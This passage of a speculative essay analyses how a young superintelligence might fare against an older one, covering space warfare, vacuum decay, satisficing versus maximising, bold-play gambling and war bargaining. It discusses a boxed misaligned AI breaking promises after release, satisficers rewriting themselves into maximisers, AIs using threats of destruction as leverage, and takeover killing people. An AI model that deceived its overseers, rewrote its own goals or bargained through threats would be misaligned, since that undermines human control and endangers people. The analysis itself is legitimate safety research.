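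The review's most serious objection is that Millidge assumed two equal sides, which makes his result close to circular. An elder is unlikely to be equal to a newcomer, but while greater resources would let it fight a war, they would not make the war worthwhile. Suppose a newcomer uses 1 per cent of a galaxy's resources to defend it, and an attacker must use 200 times as much to win. The elder would use up two galaxies' worth of resources to gain one, a net loss whether it owns ten galaxies or ten million. In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin applies this reasoning to a paperclip maximiser, which would end up with more paperclips by staying in its own galaxy than by invading others. He expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it.

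This protects the newcomer only from an older superintelligence that fights when it expects to gain more than it loses. One that hates what the newcomer does with its galaxies, or fears what the newcomer will do later, might attack even at a net loss.

Attack and defence are closer to balanced at short range. Millidge still gives the defender a small advantage within a galaxy, but attackers there aim their beams using information that is years or centuries old instead of millions of years old. Within a solar system the delay almost vanishes. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that energy weapons might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. Lieutenant Colonel Brad Townsend argues in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020) that the common belief that attackers have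 the advantage in Earth orbit is mistaken, and that it pushes states into arms races that leave them less safe. Two AIs could make the same mistake if neither could tell how strong the other's defences were.

### More time to prepare

The defender Millidge describes is safe only if it scattered before the attack, because a laser gives no warning. But a mind spread over such distances thinks more slowly than one packed into a small space, because signals take longer to cross it. A newcomer that prioritises fast thinking and gathers its machines around a few bright stars would be an easy target for years or millennia. Humanity is an easy target now, since everyone lives on a planet whose orbit an astronomer could predict far into the future.

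An elder could have finished scattering before the newcomer existed, but in the worked case it can't strike early. It started 500 million years ago, a billion light years away, so even a laser fired on its first day would not reach Earth for another 500 million years. The two frontiers would meet 250 million years from now, and a newcomer that spreads at nearly light speed would have all that time to prepare the places it settled first.

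Spreading also takes little energy. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that a civilisation with a Dyson sphere around the Sun could launch probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's output. Few probes are needed because they copy themselves on arrival. Low-energy launches help attackers too, but unlike settlers in an empty galaxy, attackers face defenders when they arrive.

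The newest colonies, near the border, would be weak because neither side would have had time to take apart the stars there. Millidge expects short wars in galaxies that two colonisers reach at about the same time. The older superintelligence might well win them. But if the newcomer lost every galaxy within 10 million light years of its edge, it would still keep 88 per cent of its territory.

### Weapons that nobody can stop

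Millidge's conclusion holds only if no weapon can overcome distance and dispersal. The most likely candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough event could tip a small region into a more stable one. This would create a bubble with different physics that grew at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached without warning.

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that weapons like this will eventually be decisive. Countries took thousands of years to create, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone expects destruction to remain much faster than creation at the limits of technology, so a hostile superintelligence with no wish to survive would beat a benevolent one. He guesses that vacuum decay is 50 per cent likely to be possible and would certainly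 end a galactic civilisation if someone triggered it. He thinks self-replicating killing machines are certainly possible, and gives a 75 per cent chance that they could end such a civilisation.

A single actor could start such a disaster. Suppose each of 100 billion star systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting one. The expected number of disasters is then 0.1 per century, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and above 99 per cent after 5,000. Stone concludes that if aliens exist, no galactic civilisation will last for billions of years, however well it runs its own affairs.

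The calculation treats the systems as independent. If one AI controlled all of them through identical copies, a policy of never setting off vacuum decay would hold everywhere or nowhere, and adding systems would add little risk. In a follow-up post, Stone calls this kind of convergence one of the strongest reasons to doubt the danger. He also leans towards thinking that ordinary war in space favours defenders, and puts the chance that galaxy-ending risks are real at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the day. That view limits the earlier claim that conflicts between stars will favour attackers almost entirely to weapons like vacuum decay.

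According to one reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, most of the disasters on Stone's list either can be defended against, as killing machines can, or depend on doubtful physics. This seems right about the list, but vacuum decay alone would be enough. Another reply suggests that probes fleeing in opposite directions at nearly light speed would put some survivors out of reach. This can work because the expansion of space carries distant regions apart faster than light can cross between them. Without that expansion, a bubble of vacuum decay growing at light speed would eventually catch anything slower. Whoever set off the bubble would still lose everything nearby, so it is a poor way to win territory.

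### When the newcomer loses

The newcomer is almost certainly doomed if a hostile elder reaches it within its first few thousand years, before it has scattered or finished improving its technology. The fast, visible elders of the grabby model rarely arrive that early, but a hidden elder in our galaxy could. Millidge takes Earth's survival as some evidence that no such elder is hostile, since life here has been visible from other galaxies for hundreds of millions of years. Wiblin adds that an elder which hasn't destroyed Earth in a billion years is unlikely to do it in the next thousand. But Earth has never had a superintelligence, and an elder that tolerates life and human civilization might still destroy a rival.

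A newcomer that meets its first elder after tens of millions of years would lose some border galaxies, but most of its territory is probably safe, as long as technology has a ceiling that the newcomer can reach by then and nobody can use a weapon like vacuum decay. Over billions of years, an elder with 27 times the resources could wear it down, if the elder cared enough to commit the resources needed.

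In other cases the newcomer would lose but could do damage first. Luke Perrin, another reader on Slate Star Codex, pointed out that a losing AI might be able to ruin both sides' star systems, only its own, or neither. If attacking is as easy as Stone feared, even a small, weak newcomer could ruin most of what the elder owns. If defending is easy, the newcomer could ruin only its own territory, and even that would be hard. Breaking up a star like the Sun takes about as much energy as the star gives off in 30 million years, and the elder could still collect the hydrogen afterwards. The newcomer could wreck its own machinery much faster, but the elder could rebuild it.

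## What should an agent do when it will almost certainly lose?

A newcomer has almost no chance of winning a war against a hostile elder that reaches it within a few thousand years of its creation. It still has to decide whether to put everything into defence, give its makers the best few thousand years it can, or do some of both.

A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility. Let p be the chance that the newcomer's contest with the elder is winnable. For each option, let W be what the option is worth if the contest is winnable, and L what it is worth if the contest is lost whatever the newcomer does. Then:

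expected utility = p × W + (1 − p) × L

### When the odds drop out

Suppose a newcomer must choose between two defence plans. If the elder is beatable, scattering the newcomer's machines saves territory worth 600, and fortifying its home star saves territory worth 400. If the elder is unbeatable, neither plan saves anything. When the probability that the elder is beatable is 0.5, scattering has an expected value of 300 and fortifying 200. When the probability is 0.001, the expected values are 0.6 and 0.4.

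Scattering has the higher expected value whenever p is above zero. L is the same for both plans, so (1 − p) × L adds the same amount to each, and multiplying both values of W by the same p doesn't change which is larger. A maximiser in this position therefore acts as it would if it knew it could win. Similarly, when a bridge contract can succeed only if a particular opponent holds the king, bridge players assume that opponent has it and plan the hand accordingly.

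The odds matter again when the agent has an option that is worth something even if it loses. Suppose contesting the future is worth 1,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing, while a short good life is worth 10 for certain. Contesting has an expected value of 1,000p, so an agent that maximises expected value contests if p is above 1 per cent and otherwise takes the short good life. In general, the threshold for p is the certain value divided by the value of winning.

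Resistance might also make defeat worse, for example by provoking an elder that would have let the newcomer's makers die out peacefully. If a failed contest is worth −50 instead of 0, contesting is the better choice only when 1,000p − 50(1 − p) is more than 10, so p must be above about 5.7 per cent.

A newcomer may not have to choose between a short good life and contesting, because sending out probes takes so little energy. Suppose the short good life is worth 10 and contesting is worth 1,000p, where p is the chance of winning. A mixed plan that keeps 99 per cent of the first value and 90 per cent of the second is worth 9.9 + 900p. This is better than either pure option when p is between about 0.011 per cent and 9.9 per cent. So if preparing takes few resources, a newcomer should prepare even when its chances are very poor.

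The chance p should also include the chance that no elder exists. If a newcomer is 95 per cent sure that an unbeatable elder is coming, and otherwise expects to have the future to itself, its p is 5 per cent. Contesting is then worth 50, five times as much as the short good life.

### Settling for enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people can do such calculations in complicated situations. He suggested that they often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead, with the boundary set by an aspiration level. For example, someone selling a house might accept any offer of at least $15,000. The next year Simon named this behaviour satisficing, and an agent that does it is called a satisficer.

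Simon argued that a seller who would rather have $25,000 may still have reason to accept $16,000, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. He also showed that a seller who knows the odds of future offers should set today's minimum at the price they would expect to get by refusing today and choosing well afterwards.

Suppose one offer arrives each day, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal likelihood, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the third day the seller must accept any offer, which will average $15,000, so the seller should accept no less than $15,000 on the second day. The second day's offer has a 50% chance of exceeding that minimum, and offers that do average $17,500. The minimum on the first day is therefore halfway between $17,500 and $15,000, or $16,250. The seller satisfices by taking the first offer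 that meets the day's minimum, and setting the minimums this way also maximises the expected sale price. Simon thought that most real sellers, who don't know the odds, start with a high minimum and adjust it as offers come in.

When outcomes are uncertain, an agent can apply a level in several ways. Simon's original rule requires every possible outcome of an option to be satisfactory. Other writers require only that the option's expected utility reaches the level. An agent could also pick whichever option has the best chance of reaching the level. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalises Simon's idea by scoring an outcome 1 if it is above the level and 0 if it isn't. The average score is the chance of beating the level, so an agent that maximises the average score maximises that chance.

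These rules give very different advice in the example of the contest and the short good life.

| Rule | p = 0.5 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | Contest | Short good life | Short good life |
| Any option with expected utility of at least 10 | Either | Short good life | Short good life |
| Any option guaranteed to pay at least 10 | Short good life | Short good life | Short good life |
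| Any option with expected utility of at least 500 | Contest | Neither | Neither |
| Best chance of getting at least 500 | Contest | Contest | Contest |

At p = 0.5, a satisficer content with 10 may choose the short good life over an even chance of 1,000. A satisficer that maximises its chance of reaching 500 would still gamble when p is one in ten thousand, because the short good life cannot reach 500. So you can predict little about what an AI would do when nearly beaten from knowing that it is a satisficer, unless you also know what level satisfies it and how it treats risk.

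### When nothing is good enough

If the level is 500 and p is 0.0001, the expected utility is 0.1 for contesting and 10 for the short good life. Neither reaches the level, so plain satisficing can't be used to choose between them. Simon accepted that his rule did not guarantee a solution, and there are several ways to repair it.

The newcomer could lower its level. Simon thought people do this when they have trouble finding anything satisfactory. If the level falls gradually from 500, the first option to meet it is the short good life, at 10.

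A satisficer could also take the option whose expected utility is nearest its satisficing level. When every option falls short, that is the one with the highest expected utility, so the satisficer acts as a maximiser.

If the newcomer instead maximises its chance of reaching the level, it contests. This makes sense only if missing the level by a little is as bad as missing it by a lot. Otherwise, the newcomer throws away 10 for a one in ten thousand chance of reaching the level.

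Finally, it could look for more options. Simon wrote that a more persistent agent searches more and lowers its aspiration level less. He had given students and friends a problem in which one choice led to either a very large profit or ruin, and they couldn't calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the choices he offered and tried to invent safer ones. A newcomer should probably also look for alternatives it might have, such as hiding, fleeing or bargaining, before it accepts that it must either fight or enjoy its last years.

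An agent that refuses to lower the level can do much worse as a result. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a satisficer that chooses repeatedly among slot machines without knowing how often each pays. It values each machine at its average payout minus the level, multiplied by the machine's share of past tries, and plays the machine with the highest value. If no machine reaches the level, all the values are negative, and a machine looks better the less often the satisficer has tried it.

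Suppose two machines give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a satisficer's level is 0.9. The machines fall short of that level by 0.3 and 0.5. The satisficer keeps switching between them so that 0.3 times the first machine's share of tries stays about equal to 0.5 times the second's. It therefore plays the worse machine 37.5 per cent of the time forever, and averages 0.525 instead of the 0.6 it would get from the better machine alone. If its level were 0.5, it would normally settle on the better machine. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues found that adjusting an unattainable level in response to evidence reduced losses. But a newcomer may fight only one war, so it would have to work out from other evidence that its level was too high.

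### Bold play

An agent that needs to reach a fixed target against bad odds often does best by taking large risks. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the mathematics in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). Suppose a gambler has 1 unit of money, needs 8, and can only make even-money bets that win 40 per cent of the time. In bold play, the gambler stakes everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Three wins in a row turn 1 into 8, so bold play succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent.

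Suppose a gambler starts with one unit and is 1.5 times as likely to lose each bet as to win it. Betting one unit at a time until reaching 8 or going broke succeeds with probability (1.5 − 1)/(1.5⁸ − 1), or about 2.0 per cent. Dubins and Savage proved that in games like this no strategy does better than bold play, which means betting everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

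Small bets do worse because the gambler stakes more money in total at bad odds. Each unit staked loses 0.2 on average. The bold gambler stakes 1 unit, then 2 with probability 0.4, then 4 with probability 0.16, for an average total of 2.44. He therefore loses 0.488 on average and keeps 0.512, which equals a 0.064 chance of ending with 8 units. The cautious gambler stakes about 4.2 units on average and keeps about 0.16.

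An agent that maximised expected money wouldn't bet at all, since keeping 1 unit is better than ending up with 0.512 on average. But an agent that valued 8 units at 1 and anything less at 0 would play boldly. So a real threshold in what the agent values justifies the gamble. A friendly AI might have one, for example if its makers can survive on one well-defended planet but not on half of one.

When the odds are favourable, small bets become the better choice. If each bet wins 60 per cent of the time, single-unit bets succeed about 35 per cent of the time and bold play only 22 per cent. If wars worked like this, a weak newcomer should want one decisive battle, and a strong elder should want many small ones. The comparison is loose, because the odds of a bet don't depend on its size, while committing a larger force usually improves the odds of a battle. An elder could also refuse to fight the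 decisive battle.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

People interested in AI safety have hoped that a satisficer would be less dangerous than a maximiser, because it could stop once it had enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that an AI able to rewrite itself might not stay a satisficer. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, a 90 per cent chance of having made ten paperclips is enough. An easy way to reach that level might be to turn itself into a maximiser with the same utility function. The maximiser's decisions would be at least as good by that measure, and building it could be easier than working out a detailed plan.

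One reader asked why a satisficer that had already reached its level would bother to become a maximiser. Armstrong replied that becoming one would be a satisfactory act, while staying a satisficer might not be. In 2015, he wrote that the real problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. If it only needs to press a button that makes one paperclip, it could press the button and stop, but it could equally well first send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese.

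Another reader, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer has a reason to rewrite itself. Sally, whose level is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is 8.5, below her level. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expected utility to 9 and meet her level, so she turns herself into a maximiser.

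This depends on Sally deciding one step at a time. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation, could plan from the start to refuse the 9. It would behave like a maximiser in this game without rewriting itself, though in other games it might still choose any policy that reached its level.

Replies to *Satisficers want to become maximisers* also pointed out that a satisficer may accept a gamble it will almost certainly lose, a problem that matters more to an AI facing defeat. A 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it satisfies an agent that wants an expected value of at least 9. If the agent instead counts no more than 9 paperclips in any one outcome, the same gamble is worth only 9 × 10^-100, and the agent would much rather have 9 paperclips for certain. A designer who wants an AI that won't stake everything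 on a remote chance should therefore cap the value of each outcome rather than the expected value.

Armstrong allowed an exception to his argument for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser, as an elder might. One reader suggested that a satisficer could avoid opposition by making very modest demands. So a newcomer might have good reason to remain a satisficer, if the elder could tell that it was one.

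In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong listed properties that a safer satisficer should have. It should not cause large effects for small gains, give much effective help to a maximiser of its own utility, or put up much effective resistance to an AI trying to minimise that utility. Armstrong summed up a design based on these ideas by saying that satisficers make "poor allies and weak enemies". This would be reassuring in an AI whose goals might be wrong, but bad in humanity's only defender. If the AI's utility were human welfare, it would offer little resistance to an elder that wanted humans to suffer, and it might be no better against one that merely wanted the Sun.

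### Aiming at a target

Other researchers try to avoid maximising altogether. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected values it could achieve. If its model of the world is right, it can hit any target within that range.

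In one of the project's examples, an agent wants apples from a market that sells them in packs of three, and it can buy one pack or two. If it walks, it is certain to get there, so it can expect between 3 and 6 apples. If it takes public transport, it has only a two-thirds chance of getting there in time, so it can expect between 2 and 4. It can get an expected 5 apples, for example by walking and then buying two packs with probability two thirds and one pack otherwise, but it cannot get an expected 7.

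An agent can meet a target on average and still do something terrible. SatisfIA gives the example of an AI told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The AI could meet this target in expectation by choosing at random, with the right odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithms therefore choose from less extreme actions where they can, and they can use extra safety tests to narrow the choice.

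*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. As events unfold, the algorithm moves and shrinks the set of acceptable results so that the agent can still achieve them. A newcomer's designers might ask for a minimum chance that it survives a war and a limit on how much it destroys.

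These designs don't solve the problem of near-certain defeat. At p = 0.0001, the feasible range runs from 0.1 (the contest) to 10 (the short good life), so a target of 500 is out of reach and somebody has to set a new one. If the new target were exactly 5, the newcomer would have to choose the contest about half the time, even though the short good life is worth a hundred times as much. A target of "at least 5" avoids this, but the newcomer could then maximise again. The guarantees also require an accurate model of what will happen, and a newcomer is unlikely to have one when it faces an older superintelligence.

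### Is it rational to settle for less?

Simon defended satisficing mainly as a way to cope with limited knowledge and computing power. That defence is weaker for a superintelligence, which has more of both. The philosopher Michael Slote went further in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), arguing that it can be rational to turn down something better even when you know it is better and could easily have it. One of his examples is a person who has had a good lunch and declines an afternoon snack they would enjoy, because they are fine as they are.

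Ben Bradley attacked the moral version of this view in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). If an act is right whenever its results are good enough, it can be right to go out of your way to prevent a better result. Suppose a friendly AI counts saving ten planets as good enough, and a rescue already under way will save a thousand. By that standard, the AI could stop the rescue, save only ten, and do nothing wrong. A satisficer can reply that settling for less is acceptable only when doing better would require a sacrifice. Bradley considered versions of the view with this kind of restriction and argued that they fail too.

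His objection seems decisive against settling for less when an agent could have more without giving anything up. A newcomer that takes the short good life isn't doing that, because it would have to give up a guaranteed 10 to contest. But this doesn't give it a reason to satisfice, since a maximiser also takes the short good life when p is below 1 per cent. The two choose differently only when p is higher, and then the satisficer needs a reason to refuse a gamble that is better on average.

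One possible reason is diminishing returns. An agent is readier to settle if a prize a hundred times as large is worth less than a hundred times as much to it. Another is a dislike of risk itself. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argued that a rational agent may give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. For example, an agent might start with the value of the worst outcome and add the possible gain multiplied by p² instead of p. It would then value the contest at 1,000p² and switch at p = 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. This gives a cautious newcomer a reason to settle more often without ever turning down an improvement that has no downside.

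### Tiny chances of enormous value

A maximiser will give up a good life for almost any chance of a large enough prize. Suppose a friendly AI thinks that the whole future is worth 10^30 times as much as a short good life for its makers. It should then contest the future whenever its chance of winning is above 10^-30. Nobody knows how to tell a chance of 10^-30 from one of 10^-40, so whether the makers get their good life would depend on a guess that nobody can check.

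Yudkowsky named this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance you give his story, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

An old response is to ignore very small chances. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 ignores a similar chance of dying within the next day. But the result of such a rule depends on whether you judge the parts of a plan separately or together. Suppose a newcomer could hide 100,000 small refuges, each with an independent one in 20,000 chance of surviving the elder. If it judged each refuge separately, it would ignore them all, even though building them all would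 give a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one survives. Any such rule should therefore apply to whole plans rather than to their parts.

Another response is to put a ceiling on utility. If no future could be worth more than 100 times a short good life, the newcomer should never contest when p is below 1 per cent. But a ceiling makes an agent extremely cautious when it is already doing well. If the ceiling is 1,000 and an AI is certain of 990, it should refuse a gamble that offers a 98.9 per cent chance of any future, however good, and otherwise nothing.

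Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argued in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of weighing tiny chances of enormous payoffs has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life.

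To avoid this, you have to refuse some swap, which means turning down a vastly better prize because of a tiny extra risk. Or you can say that each swap is an improvement but the last ticket is still worse than the first, in which case "better than" is not transitive. Some philosophers accept the gamble instead. Hayden Wilkinson defended this view in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), partly because the alternatives also have strange consequences.

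The paradox gives a newcomer good reason to distrust any plan that sacrifices a certain good life for a chance too small to estimate, but no reason to surrender when it would gain nothing by surrendering. If its makers will die at the same time and in the same way whether it surrenders or tries to save them and fails, it loses nothing by trying, and it should try even if the chance of success is 10^-30.

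## Would a stronger superintelligence bargain with a weaker one?

A newcomer that is certain to lose everything gives up nothing by fighting, but the elder may still lose something in the fight. If the two can communicate, the elder might do better to give the newcomer something in exchange for not fighting. Political scientists have studied the same problem in wars between states.

### The range of deals

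The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. Both sides lose something in a war, so both would be better off agreeing on its likely result beforehand. He showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, there is always some deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 to each side, the elder would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 0.05 in the fighting whoever won.

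1. The elder expects 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.85.
2. The newcomer expects 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 from war, so it prefers any deal that leaves the elder less than 0.95.
3. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the elder between 0.85 and 0.95.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width, 0.10, is the total loss that fighting would cause both sides, as a fraction of the prize's value. If a war uses up one galaxy's worth of the elder's resources, the elder's loss is 0.05 when the prize is 20 galaxies, but 0.5 when it is two.

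KT, a reader of Alexander's story on Slate Star Codex, doubted that two AIs with directly opposite values could reach an agreement. KT is right if their values are opposite in every respect. An elder that wanted only to minimise what the newcomer maximises would count each of the newcomer's losses as a gain, so war would do no harm that both wanted to avoid. But if both also cared about energy, and war would waste it, they might have something to agree on.

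Two AIs that want different things can often do better than splitting everything in proportion. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an elder that wanted only energy could leave Earth its sunlight and collect the rest. An Earth AI that cared mainly about its makers' home would keep most of what it valued. In a values handshake, the two AIs merge their goals and can use such differences everywhere, because each resource goes to whatever use ranks highest under the merged goals.

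### Where in the range they would settle

If the elder can make one final offer, as in Fearon's simple model of a crisis, it should demand just under 0.95. The newcomer would then get barely more than it expected from war, and the elder would keep nearly all of what the two save by avoiding war.

When both sides can hold out for better terms, economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Here, the elder would get 0.85 without a deal and the newcomer 0.05. If a deal gives the elder x and the newcomer 1 − x, the product of their gains is (x − 0.85) × (0.95 − x). This is largest at x = 0.90, so the elder gets 0.90 and the newcomer 0.10, and each gains 0.05 from the deal.

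The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that only this rule meets four conditions. It never passes over a deal better for both sides, and it treats sides in identical positions alike. Removing deals the two sides wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result, and neither does changing the units in which either side measures utility. The last condition is useful here because nobody knows how to compare a paperclip maximiser's satisfaction with human welfare.

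When utilities are linear, so that twice as much territory is worth twice as much, each side gets what it expected from war plus half of what the deal saves. Suppose a newcomer is certain to lose but can destroy 2 per cent of the winner's prize. Without a deal, the elder gets 98 per cent and the newcomer gets nothing. A deal saves the other 2 per cent, so the newcomer gets 1 per cent. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that is a billion star systems.

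The Nash solution predicts the outcome for bargainers with equal patience and skill. An elder that could make the final offer would concede almost nothing, while the newcomer could get almost 2 per cent if it made the final offer instead.

### Diminishing returns

A bargaining range can exist even if war wastes no resources, because an agent with diminishing returns dislikes gambling with its territory. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the territory is worth half as much as the whole. If the elder wins with probability 0.9, war is worth 0.9 to it. A certain share of 0.81 is also worth 0.9, the square root of 0.81, so the elder accepts any certain share above that.

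The newcomer expects a utility of 0.1 from this war, so it accepts any share above 1 per cent. Both sides prefer a deal to war if the elder gets between 81 and 99 per cent, and the Nash bargaining solution gives the newcomer about 8 per cent.

The elder's dislike of risk barely helps a newcomer that is certain to lose, because the elder then has almost no risk to avoid. The newcomer's own diminishing returns can hurt it, because the first few stars are worth so much to it that it has less reason to hold out for more. Suppose a doomed newcomer can destroy 2 per cent of the prize and has square-root utility, while the elder's utility is linear. The Nash bargaining solution gives the newcomer two thirds of 1 per cent of the prize, compared with 1 per cent if its utility were also linear.

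A commenter correctly pointed out that a linear paperclip maximiser would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of everything to a guaranteed half, but this rules out only an equal split. If war destroyed nothing, such an AI would be indifferent between fighting and taking a guaranteed 50.001 per cent, and an equally linear opponent would be indifferent between fighting and taking the rest. If war would even slightly reduce what each could expect to get, both would prefer that split to fighting. The stronger AI would accept even an equal split if war would reduce its expected share by more than 0.001 per cent of the universe.

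Another commenter, Eponymous, expected older AIs to receive larger shares. Eponymous also suggested that an older AI would get all the gains from a deal if both sides knew their relative strength and neither minded risk. This seems right about the part of a deal that works like insurance, because an AI that knows it is stronger has no need to insure itself against being weaker. But a newcomer that can do damage can still bargain by offering not to.

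An agent that values each extra bit of its share more than the last is harder to satisfy. If its utility is the square of its share, an even chance of getting everything is worth 0.5, so it would prefer a certain share only if that share were above about 71 per cent. Two such AIs couldn't both get that much. Fearon compares leaders with this attitude to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many. But two such AIs could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses from fighting, provided the loser accepted the result.

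### What the weaker side can wreck

Luke Perrin, who asked on Slate Star Codex what a losing AI could ruin, thought the answer would decide the terms of a deal. Suppose the elder holds territory worth 90 and the newcomer holds territory worth 10. The elder is certain to win, and war costs it nothing apart from what the newcomer destroys. With linear utilities, the Nash solution gives these results for Perrin's cases:

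| What the newcomer can destroy | Elder's value from war | Elder's share in a deal | Newcomer's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All its own territory | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| All its own territory and 99 per cent of the elder's | 0.9 | 50.45 | 49.55 |

These numbers match Perrin's guesses. A newcomer that can destroy nothing should enjoy its resources until the elder takes them. One that can destroy only its own territory has to give some of it up. One that can ruin almost everything on both sides gets nearly half, although it started with a tenth.

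The split is nearly equal only if attacks are very hard to stop. Defenders seem to have the advantage between galaxies, so a newcomer is more likely to be able to destroy only its own territory, and probably not all of it. If it could ruin just a fifth of what it holds, worth 2, the deal would give it 1.

Good defences also give the newcomer leverage. If the elder would lose 20 in conquering the newcomer's territory, it would expect to end the war with 80. It already has 90, so it would do better to leave the newcomer alone. The newcomer could then keep its 10 without threatening to destroy anything.

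Another reader, moridinamael, suggested that a weak AI could fire so many fast projectiles that the elder would have to devote a lot of resources to stopping them. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* estimates that launching a projectile takes about a million times as much energy as deflecting it. A doomed newcomer might fire anyway, having no better use for its energy. But if it had a ninth of the elder's energy and used all of it on projectiles, the elder would need only about one ten-millionth of its own energy to deflect them. Decoys would force the elder to use more, but they would have to be very good for the newcomer to get much from the elder in return for ceasing fire.

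A friendly AI might also be unable to use some of its leverage. To use a threat to ruin worlds, it would have to be willing to ruin ones where its makers, or harmless aliens, could have lived. The elder might also not believe the threat, because carrying it out after a refusal would usually gain the friendly AI nothing.

### Paying for leverage

Soares argues that sophisticated decision theory does not make AIs generous. In his view, a misaligned AI would cooperate with its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma only because it gets more of what it wants that way. It would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock does the same thing whatever the AI chooses. He therefore rejects some people's inference that an AI which cooperates with its copy would also leave humanity a few stars, as one reasonable agent to another.

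The newcomer that asks for 1 per cent and can destroy 2 per cent faces the same problem. The table gives the percentage of the prize the elder ends up with.

| What the newcomer would do | Elder pays | Elder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fight whether or not the elder pays | 97 | 98 |
| Surrender whether or not the elder pays | 99 | 100 |
| Fight only if the elder refuses | 99 | 98 |

A concession benefits the elder only if it changes what the newcomer does. If the elder is unsure whether it will, the concession must reduce the chance of destruction by more than half to be worthwhile, because the elder gives up 1 per cent and can save at most 2 per cent.

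Soares mainly discusses humans who have a misaligned AI locked in a box and want to release it in return for half the universe. Suppose it looks trustworthy enough that they give it an even chance of keeping its word. They release it, expecting a quarter of the universe on average. An AI that planned to betray them would look the same, so they would release it too, and it would make twice as many paperclips by keeping the whole universe. The AI has a reason to keep the deal only if the humans could have told beforehand that it planned to break it. Soares suspects that anyone who understood an AI's mind that well could build a friendly AI instead.

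A newcomer superintelligence is in a better position than those humans because it may be able to understand the elder's reasoning, and it can fight if the elder breaks its word early. But the argument still applies to any newcomer that expects good treatment merely because it and the elder use the same decision theory.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Soares that decision theory won't get humanity a large fraction of the universe, but argues that this doesn't rule out a misaligned AI spending a tiny fraction on what living humans want. He considers it somewhat likely that the fraction would be at least between a millionth and a trillionth. Soares puts one star system at about 10^-24 of the resources within reach, so a trillionth would be about a trillion star systems, roughly ten times as many as in the Milky Way.

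Soares accepts that a star system is easier to get than half the universe, but it is still worth a lot of paperclips. A paperclip maximiser might spare one if there were even a one in 10^24 chance that humans had made its release depend on its giving them one. Soares thinks a superintelligence could lower its estimate below that by studying what the humans had actually checked. It would need about as much evidence as correctly predicting 80 coin tosses in a row would provide. He allows that an AI with diminishing returns might be more willing to give up its last star system.

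Soares suggests that an unfriendly AI from Earth could also store scans of human brains in case it later met aliens willing to pay for them. A friendly older superintelligence might buy the scans and give the people in them somewhere to live. Those people would owe their survival to the buyer's compassion and little to the AI's decision theory.

Greenblatt's modest claim seems plausible, because an AI needs only a very slight concern for humans, or a small reward from somebody else, to spend a trillionth of its resources on them. But he warns that a misaligned AI could still kill a huge number of people while taking control, or because it was in a hurry. It is also more plausible that an older superintelligence would leave a small share to harmless people than to a newcomer superintelligence, which could use even one star system to prepare another war, so the older one might spare the newcomer's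 makers but destroy the newcomer.

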